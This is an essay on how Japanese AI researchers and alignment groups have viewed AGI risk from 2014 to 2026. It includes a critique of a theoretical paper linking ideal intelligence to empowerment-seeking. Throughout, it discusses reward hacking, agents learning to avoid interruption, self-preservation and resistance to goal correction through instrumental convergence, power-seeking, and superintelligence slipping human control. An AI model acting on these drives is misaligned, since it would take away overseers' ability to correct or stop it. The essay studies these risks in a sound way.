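# Japanese AI researchers on AGI and alignment: Yutaka Matsuo, Hiroshi Yamakawa and the alignment community

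## Society 5.0, brain-inspired AGI and early views of AI risk, 2014–2022

Japanese AI researchers began an organised debate about the risks of their field in 2014, when the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's main scholarly body for AI, set up an ethics committee. Yutaka Matsuo and Hiroshi Yamakawa have been prominent in the debate ever since. Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, specialises in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He was the committee's first chair and has chaired government councils on AI since 2023, according to his slides *技術者の役割・未来* (2025). Yamakawa wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He joined Fujitsu's laboratories in 1992 and became director of a new AI laboratory at Dwango, a Japanese internet company,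 in 2014. His main aim in those years was to build a human-like AI, and he later turned his focus to preparing for life alongside something smarter than humans.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the range of problems people can, including ones its designers did not foresee. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources, because these help with almost any goal.

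### Society 5.0

The Japanese government's vision of a future with AI came out of its five-year science planning. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's *Report on The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015) introduced the name "Society 5.0", and the finished plan, the Government of Japan's *The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2016), followed on 22 January 2016. The name refers to a fifth stage of history, after hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and information society. This stage was also called the "super smart society", which the council defined as one that supplies products and services in the right amounts to the people who need them, when they need them, and in which everyone can live comfortably whatever their age, sex, region or language.

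The plan relied mostly on networks, which would connect objects into systems that would then share data with one another. The council gave priority to eleven of these systems, including transport and energy. It had in mind Japan's ageing population and falling birth rate, as well as the rival industrial programmes of Germany, the United States and China.

The government describes Society 5.0 as "human-centred". The 2015 definition does not contain the phrase, but it does include the idea that services should fit each person's needs and reach everyone. This idea concerns welfare and distribution, and the definition does not address whether people could keep control of very capable machines. The council expected humans to "coexist" with robots and AI, by which it meant machines that deliver customised services. It also said that AI, robotics and neuroscience would affect human existence itself,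 and that society would have to rethink its relationship with technology. The specific danger it associated with the super smart society was cyberattack, which does more physical harm once computers run more of the physical world.

### Whole brain architecture

Meanwhile, researchers who wanted to build AGI were organising. In the summer of 2013, Yamakawa and Matsuo began talking with Yuji Ichisugi of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology about whether advances in deep learning and neuroscience had made a brain-like AI feasible. These talks led to a study group by the end of that year, as Yamakawa recalled in *人工知能が人類を超える時、 何が起きるのか* (2015). Its first open meeting, on 19 December 2013, drew 100 people, and its tenth, in May 2015, drew 450.

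Matsuo's slides *人工知能の未来* (2015), "The Future of Artificial Intelligence", explain the optimism. He argued that earlier AI had stalled because humans had to decide which features of the world a program should use. Deep learning lets the machine find those features in the data. If that had been the obstacle and deep learning had removed it, he reasoned, researchers should return to their original hypothesis that AI is possible.

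The group called its approach whole brain architecture. Its central hypothesis is that the brain combines a number of learning machines, each with a well-defined function, in a set way, and that engineers can create general-purpose intelligence at or above the human level by building artificial versions of these machines and combining them in the same way. The work therefore involves reproducing the function of each brain organ as a machine-learning module, then joining the modules.

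Matsuo's slides pair brain regions with types of learning and other functions. The neocortex corresponds to unsupervised learning and recognition, for which deep learning is one candidate. The basal ganglia correspond to reinforcement learning, the cerebellum to supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), and the hippocampus to episodic memory. Another module, for emotion, corresponds to the amygdala. Joining the cortex and cerebellum modules would produce smooth movement, and joining the cortex, basal ganglia and hippocampus modules would produce thought and navigation.

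Yamakawa thought a connectome, a map of the brain's connections, could serve as a design diagram for joining hundreds of modules. The map would show a middle level of detail, coarser than single neurons. He wanted to use the brain as a rough reference, not copy it exactly. A reference is needed because software engineers normally start from a specific function and break it into parts, but general intelligence has no specific function to start from. Nobody knows how to divide it, and the brain provides a working example that is already divided into parts.

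Yamakawa set all this out in *Full Transcript* (2017), an interview with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. By then he chaired the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a non-profit that promotes the approach, and Matsuo was a vice-chair. WBAI's official goal was to achieve AGI by around 2030, a date averaged from estimates by people involved in the organisation. Yamakawa had earlier given 2023 as his own estimate, in a survey that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others ran in 2011–12. He also supposed, "for argument's sake", that a third of the work was done. That is a weak basis for a forecast, and the most capable systems of late 2026 are large language models that draw little on brain anatomy. His reasoning about what would come after human-level AI has held up better. He argued that such a system could do AI research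 itself, in many copies and around the clock, so he expected the step from one human mind to the intelligence of all humanity to take perhaps days or months. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had allowed sixteen years for the same step.

In *The Future of AI*, an abstract for a lecture in Sofia, Yamakawa repeats the 2030 target and warns that such an AGI might improve itself into an "intelligence explosion" or set itself new goals. He argues that developers and everyone else with a stake would have to cooperate from an early stage for humans to stay in control.

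### Would a brain-like machine have human values?

Yamakawa believed that a brain-like design would help with safety. In the 2017 interview he argued that engineers could more easily give a brain-like AGI "the same behavior and sense of values as humans", and that people would find it comparatively easy to communicate with even if it grew into a superintelligence. His example was a machine that looks after children and has to understand what a child feels. He considered this equivalent to value alignment.

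This is partly plausible. If a machine uses roughly the same concepts as people, it is less likely to misinterpret a vague instruction, and an overseer has a better chance of working out what it is doing. But a machine could understand people's values without sharing them, just as a good con artist understands his victims.

The inference from a brain-like design to human-like values looks weak, and most of the reasons are in Yamakawa's own account. The wiring determines which modules send signals to which. A reinforcement-learning module modelled on the basal ganglia will learn to get more of whatever its designers reward, and a coarse map of connections does not specify what to reward. Yamakawa's laboratory also studied how infants come to understand the physical world, and he said that an AI that did not acquire such knowledge as a child does would not grow up as a human does. A human-like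 outcome would therefore seem to need human-like rewards and something like a human childhood, and the architecture does not provide either.

Even if all of this worked and the AGI had thoroughly human values, it might still not be safe, given Yamakawa's view of existential risk. He said that people with only bamboo spears and a large field to fight in are very unlikely to wipe each other out, but that in a small room with bombs, it no longer matters who sets one off. He thought the greatest danger was a growing number of decision-makers who could each destroy everyone. He suggested calculating a "half-life" for humanity from the share of people who would press a big red button. If N people each press it in a given year with a small probability p, independently of one another, humanity survives the year with probability (1 − p)^N, and the half-life is about 0.69/(Np) years. In Yamakawa's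 example of 10 million people, the half-life is about 69 years if each has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing, and about eight months if the chance is one in ten million. He admitted that the calculation leaves out people who would try to stop the button-pressers, and he was unsure how useful it was.

Everyone in that model has a human brain and human values. A human-like AGI with comparable power would add one more agent able to trigger a catastrophe, and Yamakawa himself said that the risk grows if advanced AIs become decision-makers. He also observed that people tend to rank their own country above humanity, and humanity above other intelligent creatures, so a machine that copied this tendency might rank machines first.

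He also argued that open and collaborative development would make AGI the common property of humanity instead of "someone's" project. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of monopoly, but it is hard to reconcile with keeping development within a small group, because openness also gives more people access to the technology.

Yamakawa said it was not at all too early for safety research, and he warned of "normalcy bias", the habit of assuming that things will stay fine because they have been fine so far. He had proposed a network kill switch for AI systems that run in the cloud, and he conceded that no good strategy for complete safety was in sight. Ichisugi addressed safety too, in a talk entitled "Human-Like AI: Inherent Risks and Safety" at a Tokyo meeting reported in Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015).

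### The ethics committee's article of 2016

JSAI's ethics committee first met on 15 December 2014. Its members included computer scientists, a science fiction writer and a management consultant, and Yamakawa joined from the editorial board of the society's journal. According to Matsuo's slides, the members discussed at that first meeting how researchers tend to underestimate the impact of their own work.

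The committee's fullest statement is the article by Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues (2016) in *人工知能と倫理* ("Artificial Intelligence and Ethics"), published that September. Matsuo is the first of nine authors, but according to a footnote, the article presents views on which the committee had nearly agreed. It is therefore poor evidence of Matsuo's own views. It also cannot be taken to represent all Japanese researchers, and Yamakawa is not among the nine.

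Matsuo and colleagues identified a common fear in the alarming books of the time, by Kurzweil, Bostrom and others, that an intelligence would rewrite itself and evolve beyond human control. They answered that nobody knew a workable way to build an AI that modifies itself and produces something better, and that most of the experts in the committee's discussions rejected the idea of a risk from AI itself. They noted similar objections abroad. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, had complained in 2015 that people were confusing intelligence with traits that evolution gave to humans, such as the desire to survive or to dominate. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Matsuo and colleagues granted that nobody can prove such a risk to be zero, but wrote that experts found it hard to see as real at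 that stage of the technology.

Then the article turns. Experts have misjudged technology before, the authors admitted, so they ought to consider the risk seriously. They thought that a paper on how one might build a malevolent AI played to the gallery a little. Two other papers of 2016 impressed them. In one, Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain had sorted the ways in which an AI system might cause harm that nobody intended:

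- The designer gives it the wrong objective. It may then do damage on the way to its goal, or "hack" its reward, collecting it by some easy route that nobody wanted.
- The designer knows the right objective but finds it expensive to evaluate, so the system has to extrapolate from a few checks.
- The objective is right but the data or the model is inadequate, and the system explores recklessly or judges badly in unfamiliar situations.

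The other paper, from Google DeepMind, dealt with interruptibility, or how to train a reinforcement learner so that it never learns to avoid interruption by its operators. Matsuo and colleagues wrote that specialists, too, could recognise real danger in both.

The two halves of this discussion are not very consistent. The experts had set aside risk from AI itself because it seemed to require self-improvement, but the problems in the two papers can arise without it, in ordinary learning systems whose objectives are slightly wrong. According to another footnote, Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser", an AI that turns people into paperclips because its only goal is to make more of them, illustrates the same problem as the harmful side effects in Amodei's list. So the committee had accepted the core of the alignment problem while dismissing the story through which most of the public had heard of it.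 Perhaps the most charitable reading is that it objected to the predicted timing and to Hollywood's version of the risk.

The committee considered misuse by humans more realistic and more urgent. That July, police in Dallas had killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot, and the committee wanted an early international discussion of military AI, in which Japan might become known for using AI peacefully. It also worried that people grow attached to anything that converses, and that a capable chatbot might talk someone into buying things, doing wrong or falling in love. It cited Chinese men who had fallen in love with the chatbot Xiaoice and could not stop using it. A decade later, the concern about chatbots looks like one of the article's better judgements.

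The committee responded by publishing a draft code of ethics in June 2016, with ten duties for researchers such as honesty, fairness and accountability. Yamakawa reported that by 2017 the guidelines had a ninth principle, which said that AI itself should in future abide by the same ethics as the people who research it.

Not everyone in the profession shared the committee's view. Makoto Nagao, an emeritus professor at Kyoto University, warned in a lecture on networked AI, *AIネットワーク化の本質と将来*, that powerful AI systems might overrun the world if conflicts between competing systems went badly.

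The committee's main reason for calm, that nobody knew how to begin building AI that improves AI, is no longer accurate. By late 2026 the leading AI companies were using AI agents to write much of their code and do a growing share of their research, though people still direct the work.

As late as 2022, Bengio was reassuring readers in *Superintelligence* that serious researchers could not make the kind of predictions about superintelligence that were common in headlines. By 2024 he had reversed his position on the danger. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he wrote that most researchers, himself included, had expected ChatGPT's abilities to be decades away, and that nobody knew how to make an AGI behave as its developers intend. He noted that LeCun still saw some of these issues very differently.

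### Intelligence without life

Matsuo's doubts about a machine takeover did not rest only on the state of the technology. He wrote his book *人工知能は人間を超えるか* (2015) ("Will AI Surpass Humans?") in about two months from the end of 2014. In the afterword, he worried that an overheated boom would end in another AI winter, and he could not bear to see the field built up and then slammed down. This worry may partly explain his distaste for dramatic scenarios.

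Matsuo's slides of June 2015 describe the singularity argument fairly. If each generation of AI is slightly worse than its maker, the line dies out, but if each is slightly better, growth explodes. Multiplying 0.9 by itself a thousand times leaves almost nothing, while doing the same with 1.1 gives a number with more than forty digits. Matsuo then rejected the scenario on the grounds that a human is intelligence plus life, and making life is extremely hard. In the book's sixth chapter, he addressed the objection that AI might come alive through genetic engineering, writing that nobody had proposed a method with even the slightest chance of producing something that reproduces itself.

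The formula reflects Matsuo's view that goals ultimately come from self-preservation and self-reproduction, since creatures without those aims disappear. He argued that AI can find good ways to reach a given goal but has no such source of goals, so it gets them from people and remains by nature a "subsystem" of human society.

According to the instrumental convergence argument, AI could be dangerous even if nearly all of this is true. If a machine can plan and knows that someone may switch it off, it has a reason to prevent that, because it cannot reach its goal while it is off. This applies even if the machine is not alive, has no instincts and pursues only the goal its makers gave it. Matsuo had considered self-preservation only as an end in itself, but here it is a means to another goal. Bengio made this argument in 2024, saying that a drive to survive could emerge as a side effect of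 innocuous goals given by humans. He still thought it a mistake to expect AI to have human instincts, but he no longer inferred that a machine without them would be harmless.

The thesis applies only to systems that plan well enough to recognize the off switch as an obstacle, and whose objective does not already require them to accept being switched off. But the whole thesis is not needed to show the gap in Matsuo's argument. The DeepMind paper that his committee praised a year later examined how a reinforcement learner, though not alive, might learn to avoid interruption because interruption reduces its reward.

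In the same slides, however, Matsuo called the choice of goals a very serious problem. The better machines become at achieving the goals people set, the more it matters that those goals are the right ones, and he wanted the humanities and social sciences to help choose them. This comes close to the alignment problem, but it leaves out the possibility that a machine might pursue a well-meant goal in a way its makers could not stop.

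His argument is also in tension with Yamakawa's. Yamakawa hoped that machines would be safe if they resembled us, while Matsuo felt safe because he thought they would differ from us in the respect that matters. Yet the two men had started the same research programme, and its plan included a module for emotion. The closer that programme came to reproducing a human mind, the less reassuring Matsuo's formula would be.

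### Tools, autonomous systems and symbiosis

Satoshi Kurihara, a professor at Keio University who had also served on the ethics committee, classified AI differently. *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生*, his article of about 2021 on fears of AI and the symbiosis of people and AI, distinguished tools, autonomous systems and symbiotic AI. A tool, such as an automatic washing machine, has no goal of its own and carries out steps toward its maker's goal. Kurihara put the AI of his day in this class, along with robot vacuum cleaners, however wilful they may look. An autonomous system has its own goal, chooses its actions to suit the situation and can acquire new ones. Symbiotic AI, which nobody had yet built, would combine high autonomy with generality and live among people, supporting their creativity as well as their efficiency.

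Kurihara thus saw being a tool as a stage in AI's development, whereas Matsuo saw it as part of AI's nature. Kurihara expected and wanted the next stage, autonomy, and thought that Japan had not fallen behind in it as it had in machine learning. But he warned that autonomous systems would be harder to control and that developers must not let them rewrite their own goals. This rule is sensible but covers only part of the danger. An AI with a badly chosen goal does harm by keeping it, and instrumental convergence implies that it would resist having the goal corrected.

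Kurihara thought tools were unsafe too. In a flash crash, one trading program sells heavily, others react to the falling price by selling too, and the market collapses within moments even though every program works as its designers intended. He feared that weapons operating in swarms could set off a similar chain reaction. No engineer can follow all the code of an operating system any longer, and AI will be more complex still, so he thought the realistic remedy was to have AI monitor AI, with less and less room for people to step in.

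He was unimpressed by Society 5.0. He thought people already had more information than they could cope with, as well as fakes, and that a plan to gather everything into cyberspace left human beings behind. He proposed an alternative, "Humanity 2.0", which would start from individuals and what they do and build its picture of society from there.

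## The alignment groups founded from 2023 and their technical work

Before 2023, Japanese researchers who worried about AI risk mostly discussed it within organizations that had other purposes, such as JSAI and WBAI. AI Safety Tokyo started in January 2023 and runs a weekly seminar on recent safety research. Its volunteer director, Esa Koskinen, who published a review of the field's finances in August 2026, says people interested in AI safety had held gatherings in Japan since 2018, but these became regular only after the group started. Its members and guests, most of whom have other jobs, include engineers at Google and Amazon, a technology lawyer, several people from the University of Tokyo and staff of Noeon Research, an AI company.

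### The first Japan AI Alignment Conference

Conjecture, a London AI safety firm, and Araya, a Tokyo firm that works on AI and neuroscience, held the first Japan AI Alignment Conference in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023. They wanted to explain the problem of controlling AI to Japanese researchers and to show Western researchers how people in Japan thought about safety. They had planned for 30 to 40 people, but 65 took part: 27 from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online. The organisers hoped at best to start a conversation that would continue without them, and more realistically to meet two or three sharp researchers eager to work on alignment.

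Before the conference, the organisers believed that people in Japan talked about AI safety but had paid very little attention to alignment. In a survey afterwards, nearly all the Japanese respondents said they now knew more about alignment. Most respondents expressed urgency and concern and wanted to direct their own research towards the problem. Western participants found the weekend less useful, and one found it no use at all. The results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because respondents were describing their own change of mind to their hosts, and people who accept an invitation to an alignment conference are probably more open to the subject than their colleagues.

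Some participants had trouble with the ideas because of differences in language and basic concepts. A lawyer among AI Safety Tokyo's founding members suspected that the style of argument was a bigger obstacle. Western advocates often argue that a small probability of a very specific disaster calls for urgent prevention. He thought Japanese audiences would respond better to the argument that social disruption is highly likely and that more information is needed. His approach may be more persuasive, but it supports different policies, and a government could gather a lot of information about disruption without making a loss of control any less likely.

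As a result of the conference, participants set up a Slack channel that soon had nearly 150 members, some began translating alignment texts into Japanese, and Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full time. The organisers were still unsure whether the conference would have a lasting effect.

### The AI Alignment Network

Araya's chief executive, Ryota Kanai, co-founded the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a non-profit that supports alignment research in Japan. Its chair, Koichi Takahashi, runs a laboratory at RIKEN, a national research institute, teaches at Keio University and specialises in using AI and robots to do science. *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024), a talk given in June 2024, gave ALIGN's founding date as September 2024, although the group already had about 100 active members on Slack. The directors were Yamakawa, Ippei Fujisawa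 of Araya and Yusuke Hayashi. According to CCBT's profile *Hayashi Yusuke*, Hayashi had studied quantum entanglement around black holes and then worked at the Bank of Japan. Takahashi also belonged to WBAI, so ALIGN shared members with a group that had set out to build AGI.

In his talk, Takahashi said that Japan had debated AI governance for years but concentrated on immediate problems such as bias, copyright and fake news. Few people paid attention to long-term risks, and few Japanese researchers worked on alignment. He called this a missed opportunity, since Japan has many researchers and is the only Asian member of the G7. He proposed that ALIGN become a hub connecting government bodies, national laboratories, universities, companies and foreign safety organisations. He wanted alignment to be a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within eighteen months. ALIGN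 was already running webinars and study groups and was about to launch what he described as the first introductory alignment course in Japanese.

Takahashi also extended alignment in two directions, from today's AI to more autonomous future systems, and from single models to whole societies. Taken furthest in both directions, the goal was a "harmonious society" of humans, AI and AGI. The wider view makes sense because several systems that each obey their owners could still do a lot of damage together. But "harmonious" is hard to test, and someone has to decide whose idea of harmony counts.

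Two ALIGN projects show how the members hoped to make this range of problems precise. One is a mathematical study of whether, and under what conditions, a mixed population of humans, AIs and superintelligences can settle into a stable state. The other examines what happens inside a single model, using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many different parameter settings give equally good results. At each step of training, the researchers calculate the learning coefficient, a rough measure of the model's effective complexity, and look for changes that mark when the model learns a structure in its data.

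In his slides *AIアライメントの新たな地平* (2025) ("A New Horizon for AI Alignment"), Hayashi wrote that Japan was not even in the AGI race, which he thought San Francisco or the Beijing–Shanghai area would win. But he argued that outsiders could still contribute to alignment, because alignment research is fairly independent of the work of making models bigger. As evidence, he pointed out that when OpenAI invited outside researchers to test its o3 model before release, the risks it referred to all came from the work of external organisations. This example is more persuasive about outsiders' ability to find risks than their ability to fix them, since a developer has to choose to adopt a fix.

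By then ALIGN had more than 290 community members. A March 2025 list of members of a communications ministry council on AI includes Takahashi as ALIGN's representative director. In January 2026 ALIGN added an Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter to work on how humans and AIs might live together.

### Universal AI and empowerment

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argued that an ideally intelligent agent would seek power out of something like curiosity, not only because power helps it earn rewards. If they are right, that would be another problem for Matsuo's claim that machines without life have no drives of their own. Their argument is entirely theoretical and depends on four definitions.

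**Legg–Hutter intelligence** is a score for how well an agent does across all possible tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2007. An "environment" is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. If π is the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there (scaled so that it never exceeds 1), and K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. So an agent has to do well in many environments to get a high score, but the simple ones count for most.

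AIXI is Hutter's name for the agent that gets the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, giving simpler ones more weight, and shifts its belief towards those that predict its observations well. Before each move, it calculates how much reward each action would lead to under every hypothesis, assuming it acts perfectly from then on, and takes the action with the highest weighted average. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment and the search through future actions would take far too long anyway.

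Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces that search with self-prediction. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have predicted its own past actions well. The weighted mixture, written ζ, is its best guess about what it will do next. The agent evaluates each action by assuming it will then act as ζ predicts, and picks the best one. Catt and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI.

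**Empowerment** measures how much an agent's actions can determine its future states. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, an early paper on the idea, defines it as the information capacity of the channel from an agent's actions, through the world, to its sensors. Suppose a robot can reliably move north, south, east or west. In the middle of an open floor, the four moves lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a cell too small to move in, it can reach only one state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Its empowerment would also be zero on a floor so slippery that it landed on a random square whatever it did, because its actions would have no effect on which square it reached.

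Calculating empowerment exactly is usually impractical, so researchers use an approximation called variational empowerment. They train an estimator, q, to look at the outcome and guess which actions led to it. If the guesses are good, the actions must have left a clear mark on the world. Writing p for the true probabilities, variational empowerment is the average of

log [ q(actions | outcome) / p(actions) ]

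for the best available q. Multiplying and dividing by p(actions | outcome) splits this average into two parts:

variational empowerment = I − D

Here I is the mutual information between actions and outcomes, which is the real influence of the actions on the outcomes. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the estimator's. It measures how wrong the estimator is and is never negative.

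The paper's argument depends on linking empowerment to a regularisation term that Hayashi and Takahashi add to Self-AIXI. This term is a penalty that depends on the gap between the agent's self-prediction ζ and the optimal policy π*. On average, it equals a constant λ times the KL divergence between π* and ζ. They then identify the true probabilities in the empowerment formula with π*, and the estimator with ζ. D is then the same divergence as in the penalty, summed over the steps of the action sequence. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π*, so D shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises to its maximum. They conclude that an agent approaching ideal intelligence maximises empowerment.

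They also show that the same expression, with its sign reversed, appears in the free energy principle, a neuroscience theory in which agents act to reduce surprise. This is why they connect empowerment with curiosity.

### Does the agent really seek power?

The algebra of the split is correct, but the conclusion does not seem to follow from it. In the example of the robot on the open floor, I is 2 bits. An uninformed estimator gives each move a probability of one quarter, so D is 2 bits and variational empowerment is 0. With a perfect estimator, D is 0 and variational empowerment rises to 2 bits. The increase comes entirely from the better estimate, since the robot had the same four moves throughout and gained no power.

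A power-seeking agent would move to places where I is larger, but shrinking D does not make an agent do this. If all the reward is in the tiny cell, a perfect AIXI that has learned this will walk in and stay there, giving up all its options. The theorem still holds, because the agent's self-prediction can be perfect. D is then zero, and variational empowerment is at its maximum for that cell, which is also zero.

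There are smaller problems too. Hayashi and Takahashi describe the regularisation term as an established part of Self-AIXI, but they also say that the original version is the case λ = 0, which omits the term. They therefore added it themselves, and an agent would already need to know the optimal policy to calculate it. The substitution is also questionable, because an estimator infers past actions from their outcome, while a policy chooses actions before the outcome exists.

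In the paper's informal example, an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and a region with few, and both give the same short-term reward. Hayashi and Takahashi say that an empowerment-seeking agent prefers the first region because it offers more chance of discovering valuable strategies later. But that reason is instrumental, and an agent that cared only about long-run reward would make the same choice for the same reason. The example therefore does not distinguish the two agents, and the older instrumental convergence argument already implies this preference.

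Curiosity could still lead to power-seeking. *On the Controllability of AGI* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2025) gives the example of an AI devoted purely to science, which might gather resources and authority to run more experiments. The example is plausible, and it comes from someone who builds robot scientists. But power is again a means, this time to knowledge. Curiosity also need not always lead to power-seeking, since an agent that only wanted to avoid surprises might be content in an empty room.

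### The "AGI development dilemma"

In his slides *AGI開発のジレンマ* (2025) ("The AGI Development Dilemma"), Hayashi argued that an agent cannot reach AIXI without maximising empowerment, so developers who want AGI have to keep strengthening their agents' autonomy. But more autonomous agents tend to stop following their users' instructions, so he concluded that it is hard to have both AGI and obedience. His paper with Takahashi on controllability is much more cautious, claiming only that curiosity could induce power-seeking.

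Even if the theorem did establish that AIXI seeks power, the dilemma would need two further assumptions. One is that AI systems become more like AIXI as they approach AGI. But AGI only has to handle the range of problems that people can, and people do this without being close to optimal in every computable environment. The blog post that accompanied the paper acknowledges that a general system with finite computing power has to accept worse performance on particular tasks. Developers might therefore be able to build AGI that is still far from AIXI.

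The other assumption is that an agent with more control over its surroundings will be less obedient. This may be true if its goals conflict with its instructions, but empowerment measures what an agent could do. A capable assistant with a company credit card and a car has many more options than one without them, and may follow instructions just as faithfully. The dilemma is real to the extent that people want agents to act without supervision, because each unsupervised decision is a chance for a badly chosen goal to do harm, whether or not the agent is modelled as AIXI.

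A theorem about an uncomputable agent can refute a universal claim. For example, one ideal counterexample would disprove the claim that no perfectly rational reward-maximiser would ever resist its operators. Such a theorem can also show which assumptions produce a behaviour, so experimenters know what to vary. In this case, they could let trained agents choose between places with equal reward, now and later, but different numbers of options, and see whether the agents prefer the places with more options.

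Hayashi and Takahashi's analysis cannot show that any existing model seeks power, or how strongly. They acknowledge their idealised assumptions, which include unlimited computing power and a true environment that is already among the agent's hypotheses. Their convergence result applies in the limit of infinite experience, so it cannot be used to predict how an agent behaves after a finite amount of training. A trained language model also differs from AIXI, which explicitly calculates and maximises expected reward. Training uses reward to adjust a network's parameters, and the resulting network may or may not pursue reward. Finding out whether it does requires experiments on the model.

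Hayashi also presented the paper at AI Safety Tokyo's seminar, so the two groups were at least exchanging ideas.

### Conferences, money and volunteers

The community's largest public events were the Technical AI Safety (TAIS) conferences, which began in Tokyo in 2024 and returned in 2025. The 2026 edition, which had room for 300 people, took place on 14 May in Oxford with Noeon Research and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as partners. None of the eight speakers announced in *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* worked at a Japanese institution, although two Noeon staff who belong to AI Safety Tokyo joined a panel. Koskinen thought the move showed that the conference was good enough for Noeon to pitch it in Oxford, but also that Tokyo lacked the funded community to keep it.

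Koskinen spent about 120 hours examining the finances of Japanese safety groups. He estimated that they needed about $2.1 million more than they had, and that in 2027 they could make good use of about 35 researchers and 10 other staff. The groups had held about 80 events in the past year, mostly on volunteers' time. People close to him had submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and the only ones that succeeded were very small, for venue fees. He also knew roughly a dozen people who had come to Japan from overseas, done six months of independent safety research, found no funding and left the field. J-AISI, the government's safety institute, had a budget of about $56 million but made no grants.

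Koskinen calls himself an interested party, since he runs one of the groups that would benefit. His figures are a useful rough guide to scale, but his case that Japan is cheap deserves some caution. He puts the full cost of a researcher there at about $60,000 a year, against $105,000 to $140,000 in the United States. But the Japanese figure comes from average pay for mid-career researchers, and the American one from advertisements for entry-level research jobs. Someone with an offer from London or San Francisco might want more. Forty-five people at $60,000 would cost $2.7 million, so the $2.1 million presumably assumes some part-time posts or some money already in hand. It seems safer to rely on the grant record, since a field in which nearly every application fails will lose people whatever the exact size of the gap.

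### Surveys of Japanese researchers

No published survey appears to cover what Japanese AI researchers think about the risks of AGI. The nearest substitute is the Delphi survey by the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which puts the same questions to experts in two rounds. The twelfth survey, *第12回科学技術予測調査* (2024), asked about the importance and likely timing of 836 possible developments up to 2055. *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025) collected the importance scores for the AI topics. Measures to deal with a "singularity", in which AI surpasses humans, scored 78, and general-purpose AI better than human experts scored 79. Preventing the spread of disinformation scored 85, and using AI to create jobs and halve working hours scored 86.

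Respondents took preparation for superhuman AI seriously, although they rated some nearer-term uses of AI higher. Their scores measure how important they considered each topic, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The scores also do not isolate the views of AI researchers, because NISTEP had invited anyone with scientific or technical expertise to answer.

International surveys do not fill the gap either. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers around the world, collected in June and July 2024. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI, and another 4% named alignment and control. Respondents could give only one greatest worry, so someone who answered "jobs" might still have thought extinction quite likely. The survey was in English only, and the largest groups of respondents worked in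 the United States, Britain and China.

Matsuo, Yamakawa and ALIGN's directors are prominent partly because they chose to speak about AGI, so their views are not enough to establish what the field thinks. The many Japanese researchers who never write about AGI may be unworried, or they may be worried but busy with other work.

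## Yamakawa's case for symbiosis with superintelligence, 2024–2026

In 2017 Yamakawa hoped that a brain-like AGI would share human values. By 2024 he was preparing for a superintelligence that people might not be able to control at all. He calls his goal symbiosis: humans and AIs would live together and protect each other's well-being. He set out the basic case in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024) and expanded it in a lecture of July 2025, which the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* summarises. The argument runs roughly as follows:

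1. Superintelligence will probably come, because AI keeps improving and it would be hard to stop.
2. Humans may be unable to control it.
3. Whatever its original goal, it will probably try to preserve itself (instrumental convergence), and it may push humanity aside to do so.
4. Humanity also endangers itself with its own technologies, such as nuclear weapons.
5. People may be able to improve their chances of living well alongside a superintelligence, so they should prepare for this even if control fails.

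As a case for insurance, this is hard to fault. If there is a 20% chance that control fails, and preparation would cut the chance of disaster in that event from 90% to 85%, total risk would fall by one percentage point, which is worth a good deal of research. But Yamakawa went on to argue that symbiosis is humanity's most promising path, and to support that claim he has to compare work on symbiosis with other uses of the same effort, including work on control. He relies here on the fourth step. Friendly AIs, he argued, could take over managing catastrophic technologies and give humanity better odds than it would have alone, but unfriendly AIs would add a new danger to the existing ones.

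### Post-singularity symbiosis

In 2024, Yamakawa proposed a new research field, "post-singularity symbiosis", to study how humanity could adapt and survive, keeping as much of its current values as possible, once a lasting superintelligence dominates the world. He conceded that the results might not be needed, because superintelligence might take more than a century, humanity might decide to halt its development, or someone might find a way to control it. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) included the well-being of AIs among the field's aims.

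The field would have three branches:

- **Analysis** would ask what values a superintelligence might develop, what might destabilise a society of AIs, and at what point humans would stop being useful to it.
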